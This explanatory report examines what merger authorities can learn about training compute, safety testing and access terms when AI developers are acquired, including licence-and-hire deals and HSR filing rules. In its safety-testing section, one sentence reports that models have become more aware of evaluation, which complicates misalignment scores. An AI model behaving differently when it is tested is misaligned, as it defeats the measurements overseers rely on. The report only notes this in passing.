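# Disclosure of compute, safety testing and model access in acquisitions of AI developers

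## Merger review and the three kinds of information at issue

In merger review, a public authority examines a deal between companies and can block it or attach conditions. When one company buys another, customers may have fewer suppliers, and other firms may lose a supplier or sales channel they depended on. Authorities prefer to review a deal before it closes because it is hard to separate two businesses once they have combined their staff, systems and contracts.

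Purchases of AI developers are unusually hard to review. An AI developer is a company that trains its own AI models rather than only using other companies' models. Its accounts show its revenue and costs, but its competitive position also depends on three things they leave out: how much computing power went into its models, what its staff found when they tested those models for danger, and who may use the models and on what terms. The buyer and the company it wants to buy ("the target"), together called "the parties", hold nearly all of this information, so the authority has to get most of it from them.

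### Who reviews a merger, and what they must decide

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) share responsibility for merger review. Both enforce section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers. The European Commission reviews deals that meet certain turnover thresholds and assesses whether they would cause a "significant impediment to effective competition". The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looks for a substantial lessening of competition in a UK market. Under its procedural guidance, *Mergers* (2025), a realistic prospect of such harm is enough to send a deal to an in-depth investigation, but a final finding against the deal requires a likelihood above 50%.

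None of these tests covers product safety. If a reviewer learned that a target's model could help someone build a weapon, that fact alone would not be a ground for blocking the sale. In the UK, a minister can intervene in the public interest, but only on listed grounds, which concern certain media mergers, the stability of the financial system and the country's capability to deal with public health emergencies. The minister can add grounds by statutory instrument, and national security is covered by a separate law. Safety testing therefore enters merger review indirectly, as evidence of how good the target's product is and who will buy it.

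Competition review does not depend on market shares alone, either. In September 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's refusal to let Booking, which had 60–70% of online hotel agency services, buy the flight agency eTraveli, although the two hardly competed. The court found material errors in the Commission's market-share figures but let the decision stand, because qualitative evidence can support a prohibition if it is cogent, consistent and complete. Internal documents weighed heavily, according to Mondaq's *Booking/Etraveli*. This matters for AI deals, where the buyer may sell chips or cloud services and the target may sell models. The Commission's draft merger guidelines also go beyond market shares, adding theories of harm, such as the entrenchment of a dominant position, that lawyers at Freshfields, in *AI Dealmaking in an Era of Industrial Policy* (2026), consider particularly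 relevant to AI. Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* described the guidelines as due for completion by the end of 2026.

### An invented deal, and the stages it would pass through

Suppose a cloud company rents out chips in its data centres and also trains its own AI models. It agrees to pay $5 billion for a model developer. The developer rents its chips from the cloud company and earns its revenue by selling access to its models. Some of its customers compete with the cloud company.

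The buyer in this invented deal is already the target's supplier and its rival. Some real deals are similar. Amazon announced in November 2026 that it would acquire the technology of Decart, an AI startup it had worked with since the previous year, and hire its founders and engineers. Bloomberg put the price at $7.5 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Acquires Tech and Staff From AI Startup Decart* (2026). The structure resembles a licence-and-hire deal, in which the buyer licenses a technology and hires the key staff without buying the company. In the same month, two model developers, Cohere of Canada and Aleph Alpha of Germany, were in the final stages of a merger, according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026).

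Suppose that the parties to the invented deal notify it in the US, the EU and the UK. In the US, both companies file a notice with both agencies under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act. The agencies then decide between themselves which will take the case, as the FTC explains. According to Chambers, the choice is less clear for digital businesses than for hospitals or banks. The parties must wait 30 days from filing, which includes the time the agencies take to choose. If the parties file on Monday 1 March 2027, the period ends just before midnight on Wednesday 31 March. If the agency has not acted by then, the parties may close the deal without a letter of approval.

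An agency that wants to know more sends each party a Second Request, a compulsory demand for documents and data. The deal cannot close until both have substantially complied and, usually, another 30 days have passed. The agency can then drop the matter, agree on conditions with the parties or go to court. It needs an injunction from a federal district court to delay the closing any further.

The European and British authorities make the final decision themselves. In the UK, a group of independent experts who are not CMA staff makes it. A bill that would have replaced them with committees of the CMA's board appears to be off the government's agenda, according to Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026). The EU timings below come from the European Commission's *Mergers procedures*.

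| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Compulsory above size thresholds | Compulsory above turnover thresholds | Voluntary, but the CMA can open a case itself, even after closing |
| First look | 30 days | 25 working days | 40 working days |
| In-depth review | Until both parties comply with the Second Request, then usually 30 days | 90 working days, plus 15 or 20 | Up to 24 weeks, plus up to 8 |
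| Who can stop the deal | A court, at the agency's request | The Commission | The CMA's independent group |
| Source | FTC; Chambers | European Commission | CMA; Chambers |

Few deals get as far as the third row. According to Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria (2026) in *Merger Control 2026*, the Commission resolves more than 90% of its cases in the first phase, and only 3% of all notified deals have gone to the second. In the US, an overview of the first half of 2026 on Mondaq found that large technology and AI deals between suppliers and customers had drawn limited in-depth review and no enforcement. In most cases, then, the reviewer decides on information received in the first few weeks, and facts about training or testing that arrive later have no effect. Talks before the formal notice give reviewers some extra time. In the UK, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve, these talks had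 averaged 65 working days, longer than the first phase, and the CMA has promised to cut them to 40.

### Training compute, safety testing and access arrangements

**Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and 10^25 is a tenth of that. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class that includes those trained with more than 10^25 operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

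The compute figure gives a merger reviewer a first idea of the target's strength as a rival, because it indicates what the target could afford and, by extension, how many other firms could afford the same. How reliable a guide it is remains in dispute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call training compute the most suitable metric for picking out models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk. However, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic's low figure covers some models that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits better algorithms. Compute may sort models well on average and still be a poor guide to a particular company. In the invented deal, a reviewer who dismissed the developer as a weak competitor because of a modest compute figure could be wrong, since a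 developer that keeps up with larger firms on a smaller budget may be exactly the rival that the cloud company would like to remove.

**Safety testing** covers what harm a model could do or help with, and whether its safeguards hold. Anthropic, for example, publishes an automated score for misaligned behaviour, roughly conduct that departs from what the developer intends. Lower scores are better. Its smaller model Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Kaplan cautions in the same article that models have become more aware of the evaluation process, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

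The conditions of a test matter as much as the score. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in *More compute, more capability* that modest limits on the computing power a model may use during a test can understate its ability at cyber tasks. A reviewer who knows the conditions can learn something about the product's quality and risk. If banks buy from the invented developer because its safeguards hold better than the cloud company's, the deal would remove a choice that those banks value. If the developer's own testers keep finding failures that nobody has fixed, it is a weaker competitor than its sales suggest, and the buyer may be taking on a liability.

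An **access arrangement** is any term that sets who may use, host, copy, modify or test a model, and at what price. Copying a model means copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run it. For example, in January 2026 Apple announced a multiyear partnership under which its future models would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology, while Apple continued to run its own devices and private cloud. Shivam (2026), in *AI in 2026*, links the decision to delays in Apple's own AI plans.

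Terms like these can show the reviewer who stands to lose a supplier or a customer. Competition lawyers use the term input foreclosure for cases where a buyer gains control of something its rivals need, then withholds it or makes it worse. The DOJ is examining a similar question about the chipmaker Nvidia, which agreed in September 2026 to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Officials have asked whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Reuters reporting in Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. In the invented deal, the cloud company could raise prices for the developer's customers that compete with it, or cut them off. A rival cloud that had hoped to rent chips to the developer could also lose that chance for good. The contracts would show how long current customers are protected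 and whether the developer is free to move to another cloud.

### What the reviewer cannot see

The parties know all of this on the day they sign. In the invented example, the cloud company can even see the developer's demand for chips in its own invoices before the deal. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one side knows facts that the other needs and cannot easily check. The problem is made worse by the deadlines for initial review, which the FTC (2023) has described as "extraordinarily short".

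Public sources fill little of the gap. Developers usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, and outsiders' estimates can be wrong. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that people outside the company had generally overestimated the compute behind its models, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The research group Epoch AI's "best guess" is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had computing capacity equivalent to fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. That estimate is useful for a picture of the industry but would not help much with a target the size of the invented developer.

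Even outsiders with privileged access cannot pass on much of what they learn. In autumn 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but a merger authority reading them would not see most of the evidence behind them.

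Some developers have begun to publish more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing power and announces plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems. But such publication is voluntary, and the developer chooses the measures.

Unlike METR and the public, a merger authority can compel answers, but it still depends on those answers being accurate. On 19 October 2026 the European Commission formally accused a private equity firm of supplying incorrect or misleading information during the review of its €19 billion purchase of an Italian fixed-line network. The firm risks heavy fines and could lose its clearance, according to the National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026).

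## Finding out whether the deal can be reviewed

Companies send a merger authority information unprompted only when the law requires them to notify their deal. Otherwise the reviewer may first read about the deal in the press, after the staff and technology have moved. The reviewer therefore has to establish first, in each jurisdiction, whether the deal is large enough and whether it counts as a merger. The biggest AI deals to escape notification in the US did so because of what the buyer acquired, even though they were far above the size threshold.

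### How large a deal must be, and what counts as one

The main US test is the price. For deals closing on or after 17 February 2026, the HSR threshold is $133.9 million, up from $126.4 million, according to Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026* (2026). The companies must also meet size tests, but only for deals worth up to $535.5 million. The FTC revises these amounts every year, so a deal closing in March 2027 will face slightly different ones. The filing fee for a $5 billion deal is $875,000 at the rates in JD Supra's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026).

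EU merger rules use the companies' turnover, not the deal's price, to decide which deals must be notified. Under the EU Merger Regulation, the companies must notify if their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. A second test lowers those figures to €2.5 billion and €100 million but adds minimum sales in at least three member states. Neither test applies if every company earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state. A highly valued AI developer with few European customers can have too little turnover to meet either test. Germany and Austria have added tests based on deal value, which cover some of these acquisitions.

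In the UK, where notice is voluntary, the CMA can open a case only if the deal meets one of three tests. The first is met if the target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million. The second, the share-of-supply test, is met if the companies together supply or buy at least 25% of some category of goods or services in the UK and the deal increases that share. The category need not be a market in the economist's sense, which gives the CMA some latitude. The third, in force since January 2025, is met if one company already has a 33% share of supply and more than £350 million in UK turnover, and the other has a link to the UK. The two need not compete, so this test could cover a large cloud company buying a model developer.

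The three systems also define a merger differently. The HSR Act covers purchases of voting shares, of assets, and of control over partnerships and similar entities. EU law covers deals that give the buyer lasting control, meaning decisive influence over the target's strategy. The UK has the lowest threshold, "material influence" over the target's commercial policy. A minority shareholding can be enough to meet it, particularly when it comes with a board seat or a contract the target cannot do without.

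### Licences and job offers in place of a purchase

The best-documented example involves a chipmaker, not strictly an AI developer, but buyers have used the same structure for developers. Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, announced in December 2025 that Nvidia would take a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Groq's founder, president and other staff would join Nvidia, and Groq would remain independent under a new chief executive.

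Nvidia's annual filing lists a price of $17 billion, with $13 billion due on closing and $4 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Most early reports gave the price as $20 billion, and nobody has publicly reconciled the figures. Both are more than twice the $7 billion at which investors had last valued all of Groq.

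Nvidia and Groq did not file under the HSR Act. Mondaq's *When Is A Transaction That Avoids HSR A Transaction For Avoidance?* explains why. The FTC office that administers the rules has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset, whatever the price. Hiring people is not an acquisition either, so a deal that combines the two needs no filing. An Nvidia spokesperson also said, "We haven't acquired Groq," according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Acquires Tech and Talent From Inference Chip Maker Groq*.

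Nvidia's accounts fit poorly with that statement. The company booked $14.4 billion of the price as goodwill and $2.5 billion as developed technology. US accounting rules allow goodwill only when a company has bought a business, which depends partly on whether an organised workforce came with the technology. Nvidia also listed the $4 billion still unpaid in April 2026 as "accrued purchase consideration", with a note tying it to the licence. This does not settle the HSR question, because the accounting and HSR definitions serve different purposes. But a reviewer can quickly check whether a listed buyer's accounts treat a deal as the purchase of a business.

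In September 2026 the press reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had tried to avoid antitrust scrutiny. According to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*, the department opened the inquiry shortly after the deal was announced and sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. The article's two unnamed sources said that a fine was possible, that an order to undo the deal was unlikely, and that the department might find no wrongdoing. Nvidia had reported in August that its Groq-based product for running AI models was in full production.

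Nvidia used a similar structure with Poolside, a company that trained its own coding models. It agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the software Poolside used to build models, offer jobs to 109 of its staff and invest $1 billion in the remaining company. Poolside told investors in a letter that the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire", according to TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*. The three founders stayed, but the chief executive had said a month earlier that the company had fewer than 115 engineers and researchers, so the offers may have reached most of the people who could build a model.

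According to the same letter, Poolside had six weeks in late 2025 to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips, missed the deadline and lost the cluster. It estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 of those chips would have been enough to train a model close to the best, and that the following year's models would need far more. If that is right, Poolside had already stopped competing at the frontier before Nvidia made its offer, and the deal removed less competition than the price suggests. Otherwise, a struggling rival went quiet after accepting $6 billion from the main supplier of chips. An authority reviewing a notified deal could have checked the claim against invoices and training records, but here it reached the public through a letter that the company had not published.

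A February 2026 letter to the agencies from senators including Elizabeth Warren describes two earlier deals (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). In July 2025, Google paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Windsurf, which made an AI coding assistant, and hired its founders and research team. A month earlier, Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. Press reports at the time described Meta's shares as non-voting, which would take them outside the HSR Act's main category.

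| Deal | Price | What the buyer got | What became of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia–Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | Non-exclusive licence; founder, president and other staff | Still sells cloud services; valued at $3.5 billion in 2026 |
| Nvidia–Poolside, 2026 | $6 billion, plus $1 billion invested | Non-exclusive licence; job offers to 109 staff | Founders stay; a separate company is building a data centre |
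| Google–Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive licence; founders and research team | Cognition, another AI coding company, bought it |
| Meta–Scale AI, June 2025 | More than $14 billion | 49% stake; chief executive | Cut 200 employees; lost Google and other customers |
| Sources | The Energy Mag; TNW; Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren | TNW; Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren | TNW; Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren |

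The Scale AI case shows that a minority stake can change who is willing to deal with a company. Scale AI's customers left because they saw it as part of a competitor, and no authority had to find that Meta controlled it.

### Whether the US rules can stretch

Under Rule 801.90 of the HSR rules, the agencies must disregard any device that companies adopt to avoid filing and apply the law to the substance of the deal. They have rarely used it. In the 1980s some investors had a bank buy shares and hold them until the investors were ready to take them over. In 1992 the construction company Beazer paid $760,000 over a partnership it had used to buy shares in its target. In 2016 Canon paid $6.1 billion for a single non-voting share and some options in a Toshiba subsidiary, then exercised the options after obtaining clearance.

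In each of these cases the buyer ended up owning the shares, but Nvidia does not own Groq, and Groq can still license its technology to others. The Mondaq article therefore argues that Rule 801.90 should not apply without a showing of subterfuge and a lack of economic substance. That reading fits the precedents better. The senators respond that a licence open to all is worth much less once the engineers who improve the technology work for one licensee. That is a good argument that the deal harmed competition, but it does not show that the companies had to file.

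The FTC's top antitrust official said in March 2026 that acquihires appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*).

Even a successful case might bring only a small penalty. The maximum was $53,088 a day before its 2026 adjustment, according to Honigman's *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February*. At that rate, a violation lasting the 259 days from the Groq announcement on 24 December 2025 to the press reports of 9 September 2026 would carry a maximum penalty of about $14 million, less than a tenth of one percent of the price.

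In 2026 the agencies considered whether to change the rules. In January the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that no single rule could define when a hiring deal becomes an acquisition, and that the agency might issue guidance, according to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire*. In March the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), issued jointly with the Justice Department, reported an "uptick" in unreported deals that in practice eliminate a market participant. Some of these deals combined licences with hiring, and others used convertible securities, which may need a filing only when they convert into voting shares, by which time the competitor has gone. The agencies asked whether the present rules adequately cover such deals, and said they were evaluating changes that would cover certain non-exclusive licences.

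That request is a non-binding consultation. Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster* (2026) reports that the FTC expected to propose new rules by the end of 2026, and estimates from past rulemakings that moderate changes take at least 12 to 18 months to come into force. It warns that the proposal may omit topics raised in the consultation. A licence-and-hire deal signed in early 2027 would almost certainly fall under the existing rules.

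### Influence without control: Microsoft and OpenAI

Some arrangements leave the developer's staff in place and give a larger company influence through money and computing power. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) counts eight transactions between AI developers and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions have examined since late 2023. Nearly all fell outside merger law.

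The CMA's March 2025 decision on Microsoft and OpenAI gives the fullest reasoning. UK law recognises three levels of influence: material influence, de facto control and a controlling interest. Each step up counts as a new merger. The CMA found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and the deadline for reviewing that step had long passed. It therefore had to decide whether Microsoft had since moved up to de facto control.

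There was a good deal of evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. It had invested billions of dollars, held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property and had been its only supplier of computing power. But the CMA gave particular weight to recent changes that made OpenAI less dependent. OpenAI had raised money from other investors and obtained a bank credit facility. Microsoft had also given up its exclusivity as supplier in return for a right of first refusal on new capacity. This change let OpenAI build data centres with SoftBank and Oracle under the Stargate project. The CMA concluded that Microsoft's influence fell short of control, but acknowledged that there was no "bright line" between the two.

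The authority's power to review Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI thus depended partly on a compute contract, which the two companies rewrote while the inquiry was open. The decision does not show that they did so to avoid review, and OpenAI wanted more capacity than it was getting, which is enough to explain the change. In October 2025 Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal and disclosed a stake of about 27% in OpenAI.

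Vaithyanathan reads this history as showing that OpenAI never became independent. Later events seem to support the CMA on compute, since OpenAI became freer to buy it elsewhere, but Vaithyanathan has the stronger argument on ownership. A reviewer should therefore ask for all past versions of the compute agreement, with their dates, as well as the one in force.

### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay the AI developer Inflection about $650 million for access to its models and hired most of its staff. The legal form resembles Nvidia's deal with Groq, but several authorities outside the US treated the Microsoft deal as a merger.

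The CMA found in September 2024 that Microsoft had acquired a business, consisting of the team, its know-how and the licence. It then cleared the deal on its merits. The European Commission took a similar view of the structure that month, but had to drop the case for a reason explained below. Germany's competition authority said that such deals can fall under merger control, but that this one did not because Inflection had too little business in Germany.

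Inflection fell below Brazil's revenue thresholds for compulsory notice, so the competition authority, CADE, relied on Article 88(7) of the competition law, which lets it order a review of smaller deals. According to Vaithyanathan, it did so because the deal's economic substance matched that of a conventional acquisition. The power is discretionary, and CADE found that Google's comparable deal with Character.AI fell outside merger control.

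These rulings cast doubt on the suggestion in TNW's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that a licence followed by a recruitment drive does not obviously count as a merger under EU rules. After Inflection, the two can count as a merger if together they transfer the target's market position to the buyer. The harder cases will be companies like Groq, which kept a working business and could raise new money. The reviewer would need to know what share of the technical staff left, whether anyone else could realistically use the licence, and who will continue developing the technology.

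In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked Nvidia almost exactly these questions in a letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They asked for a list of the assets and staff involved, and asked what percentage of Groq's workforce Nvidia would hire and whether Groq's designs would still be available to other companies. Companies don't have to answer a letter from two senators, but an authority could include the same questions in a formal request.

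### Reaching a deal that nobody notified

**Call-in powers** let an authority review a deal that the parties had no duty to notify. The CMA has the broadest practice, but it must normally refer a completed deal for in-depth investigation within four months of closing, or of the main facts becoming public if that happens later. Italy, Denmark and Ireland are among the EU countries that can call in deals below their national thresholds.

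Under Article 22 of the Merger Regulation, a member state can refer a deal to the European Commission for review. For some years the Commission accepted referrals even from countries that had no power to review the deal themselves. In September 2024, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not do this. The seven member states that had referred Microsoft's deal with Inflection then withdrew their requests, and the Commission's review ended.

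Countries with call-in powers can still refer deals to the Commission. Italy did this in 2024 for Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for managing AI chips, and the Commission cleared the deal. According to a July 2026 summary on Mondaq, the Commission is encouraging member states to refer licence-and-hire deals that fall below the thresholds.

**Investigation after closing** is the main US route. The Clayton Act's ban on harmful acquisitions applies whether or not anyone had to file. Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions In Tech Industry* confirms that the agencies can challenge deals that were not reportable. The agencies can compel evidence with civil investigative demands, and the FTC can order companies to answer questions for a study, as it did with five companies in 2024. But no waiting period applies while the parties answer.

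**Notice under the Digital Markets Act** is the only one of these tools that requires a company to report a deal without being asked. The act places duties on very large platforms that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Under Article 14, a gatekeeper must tell the Commission about any planned merger involving digital services or data collection before completing it, however small the target. The notice covers the companies' turnover and activities, the value of the deal and the reasons for it. The Commission passes this information to national authorities, which can use it to ask for a referral.

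The duty has two gaps. It applies only to a "concentration", the EU's term for a merger, so the gatekeeper is the first to judge whether a licence-and-hire deal qualifies. It also applies only to gatekeepers, and Nvidia was not one when it made the Groq deal.

### The invented deal, done two ways

In the earlier example of the invented cloud company's $5 billion deal, the developer has 200 employees and annual turnover of €300 million in the EU and £110 million in the UK. The cloud company is a gatekeeper and is far above every threshold.

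In the first version of the deal, the buyer acquires all the developer's shares. The price triggers a US filing, the turnover triggers an EU notification, and the CMA has jurisdiction through the developer's UK sales. The parties cannot close in the US until the waiting period ends, or in the EU until the Commission clears the deal.

In the second version, the cloud company pays $4.6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the developer's models and training software, and $400 million for a non-voting stake of 8%. It hires 140 of the developer's 200 employees. The companies announce and complete the deal on the same day, 1 March 2027.

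| What the reviewer has by 31 March 2027 | Share purchase | Licence-and-hire deal |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies | A filing from each company, with deal documents | Nothing unless they open an investigation |
| European Commission | A draft or final notification, and answers to questions about it | A short Digital Markets Act notice, if the buyer accepts that the deal is a merger |
| CMA | A draft notice, if the parties choose to submit one | Press reports, and answers to any questions it has sent |
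| Training compute, safety testing and access terms | Anything in the deal documents, and a chance to ask before closing | Anything the companies have chosen to publish |
| State of the two businesses | Separate | 140 people already work for the buyer |

In the second version, the CMA has until about 1 July to order an in-depth investigation. Allowing for the 40 working days of its first phase, it would need to open a case by early May. To do that, it would have to notice the deal, obtain the licence and learn how many people had moved, all within about two months.

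The Commission would depend on the notice or on a member state for information. The short notice would give the price and the reasons for the deal, but Article 14 does not require it to cover how the models were trained or tested, or who may use them.

The US agencies could demand the developer's records at any time. But the engineers who ran the training and safety tests would by then work for the buyer, while the developer might still have the older files, so the agencies would have to send demands to both companies. They would also need to do this before the developer's remaining 60 people shut down systems they no longer had the staff to run.

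## What the first filing shows

If the invented cloud company buys all of the developer's shares, both companies must file with the US agencies, which receive their first information about the deal on 1 March 2027. Staff then have 30 days to decide whether the deal needs a longer review, and they have many other deals to read in the same month. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026) reports that companies filed 260 deals in November 2026, up from 202 in October.

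The HSR form is the same for AI developers as for other companies, and it has no field for training compute, safety testing or access arrangements. What staff learn about these subjects in the first month therefore depends mostly on what executives wrote down while considering the deal. Staff would have learned somewhat more from a longer form, in use from February 2025, but a federal court struck it down in February 2026.

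### The form now in force

The FTC's *HSR Form Instructions* (2023) divide the form into eight items. The first three identify the companies and describe the deal, including what is being bought, the price, the expected closing date and the target's business. The parties attach the signed agreement. Item 4 covers accounts and internal documents.

The remaining items cover revenue and ownership. Each company reports its US revenue under standard industry codes and marks any code in which both companies earn money. It names its subsidiaries, the holders of 5% or more of its shares, and any company in the other party's industry in which it owns 5% or more. The buyer also lists the companies it has bought in the shared industries over the past five years.

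These answers give only an outline of an AI deal. The industry codes do not separate AI models from other software, so competition between two model developers appears as an overlap in software publishing or data hosting. It may not appear at all if the companies report their model sales under different codes. Where the codes overlap, a company that operates in all 50 states can usually answer the geography question with "national".

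The ownership answers have gaps too. For corporations, the list of stakes covers only voting shares, so it would leave out non-voting shares like those Meta reportedly bought in Scale AI. The list of past purchases covers companies and assets. Since the FTC does not treat a non-exclusive licence as an asset, a buyer that had absorbed two rivals through licence-and-hire deals could leave both off.

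The developer's contract to rent chips from the buyer would be one of the most useful documents for a reviewer, but it is unclear whether the parties must attach it. The instructions cover the deal agreement, non-compete agreements and "other agreements between the parties". The last phrase, read literally, includes the chip contract. But *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, quotes the FTC's 2024 list of new and updated requirements, which includes agreements between the parties. That suggests the agency had not read the old wording so broadly.

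### The documents that come with it

Item 4(c) covers studies, surveys, analyses and reports prepared by or for an officer or director to evaluate the deal, if they discuss competition, markets or the potential for growth. Item 4(d) adds sale memoranda, presentations by bankers and other advisers, and papers on the savings or other gains the buyer expects. Several of these documents could mention compute, safety testing or model access.

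| Attachment | What it might show about an AI developer | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Board papers on the deal | How the buyer rates the target's models, and what it would cost to match them | Must discuss competition or markets to count |
| Sale memorandum | Size of training runs, main customers, safety record | Written to attract buyers; covers the past year only |
| Bankers' presentations | Rankings of developers, other possible buyers | Covers the past year only |
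| Papers on expected savings | Gains from moving training onto the buyer's chips | Must put a dollar figure on the gains |
| Deal agreement | Promises about existing customers and licences | Schedules, which often list the target's main contracts, usually stay out |
| Annual accounts | Total spending on computing | Combine training with the cost of serving customers |

The best evidence about a model usually falls outside these categories. A developer's training records, chip budgets and safety reports are ordinary-course documents, which staff write to run the business rather than to assess a sale. According to the FTC's *Item 4(c) Tip Sheet* (2016), such a document generally stays outside Item 4(c) even if an officer later consults it when deciding on the deal.

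There are exceptions. Board minutes count if they discuss the deal in the relevant terms. So does an ordinary report that someone has put in an officer's "deal notebook" with other Item 4(c) papers. If an email about the deal discusses competition, its attachments count too, whatever they contain. For example, if the buyer's chief executive forwarded a safety report with the comment that the developer's safeguards were winning bank customers, the agencies would receive the report, but they probably would not if it were forwarded without comment.

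The data room, where a seller posts files for the buyer to inspect, can lead to similarly accidental disclosures. The seller need not submit its ordinary-course files, but if an officer of the buyer downloads or prints one that analyses competitors or markets, the buyer must submit it. In the invented deal, the cloud company would have to submit a developer's report comparing its models with those of its rivals if the cloud company's finance chief had downloaded it. If only an engineer had downloaded it, the company would not have to submit it unless the engineer passed it to an officer. In either case, the company would not have to submit a bare table of test results, because the table doesn't analyse competition.

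### What the longer form would have added

The expanded form covered the same deals but required much more information about each one. The FTC's *Acquiring Person Instructions* (2024) required the buyer to explain every strategic reason for the deal that its officers, directors or employees had discussed, and to cite the pages that supported it. The buyer also had to search for deal documents held by the person leading the deal team, who is often not an officer. It had to supply the past year's board reports, and regular reports to the chief executive, that analysed competition in any product where the two companies overlapped. These reports would have included some of the ordinary-course documents that Item 4(c) leaves out.

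For the invented deal, the most valuable addition would have been the description of supply relationships. A buyer had to list any product, service or asset, "including data", that had brought in at least $10 million in the past year from the target or from businesses competing with it. It also had to give the sales in dollars, name its top ten customers among the target's rivals and describe the terms of supply. The cloud company would have had to disclose what it charged the developer for chips and on what terms other model developers rented from it, which a reviewer needs to know to judge input foreclosure.

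The overlap description covered planned products as well as current ones. For a product with no customers, the buyer had to give the date development began, its current stage "including any testing and regulatory approvals", and the expected launch date. That wording suits a drug in clinical trials but would also fit an unreleased model. The reviewer would have learned that the model was in testing and when it was expected to launch, but not the test results.

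Each party was to write these descriptions without asking the other for help. Foley & Lardner's *The “Overlap” and “Supply Relationships” Requirements Under HSR Rules* explains that each had to rely on what it already knew from its business or from normal work on the deal. Staff would therefore have received two separate accounts of the same relationship and could have asked about any differences.

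Even the expanded form had no question about computing power itself. Chip rental appeared in dollars, and a reviewer cannot calculate training compute from that figure without knowing the price per chip and the share spent on training.

### Chamber of Commerce v. FTC

The FTC proposed 34 new categories of information in 2023 and kept about 20 of them in the final rule. The dropped categories included drafts that officers or directors had reviewed and data for analysing labour markets. All five commissioners, including Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chair, voted to adopt the rule in October 2024, according to Mondaq's history of the form. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and three other associations sued in January 2025.

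The HSR Act tells the FTC to require whatever information is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a deal may break the antitrust laws. The case centered on whether that phrase gives the FTC broad discretion, as the FTC argued, or limits it, as the Chamber argued. Judge Jeremy Kernodle agreed with the Chamber on 12 February 2026, relying mainly on two precedents. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a similar phrase required at least some attention to cost. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing* (2023), the federal appeals court for the region struck down a rule that made fishing boats carry GPS trackers, because the benefits did not reasonably outweigh the costs. The FTC replied that the HSR Act requires it to write a rule, while the laws in those cases only permitted one. The judge found no such distinction in either decision.

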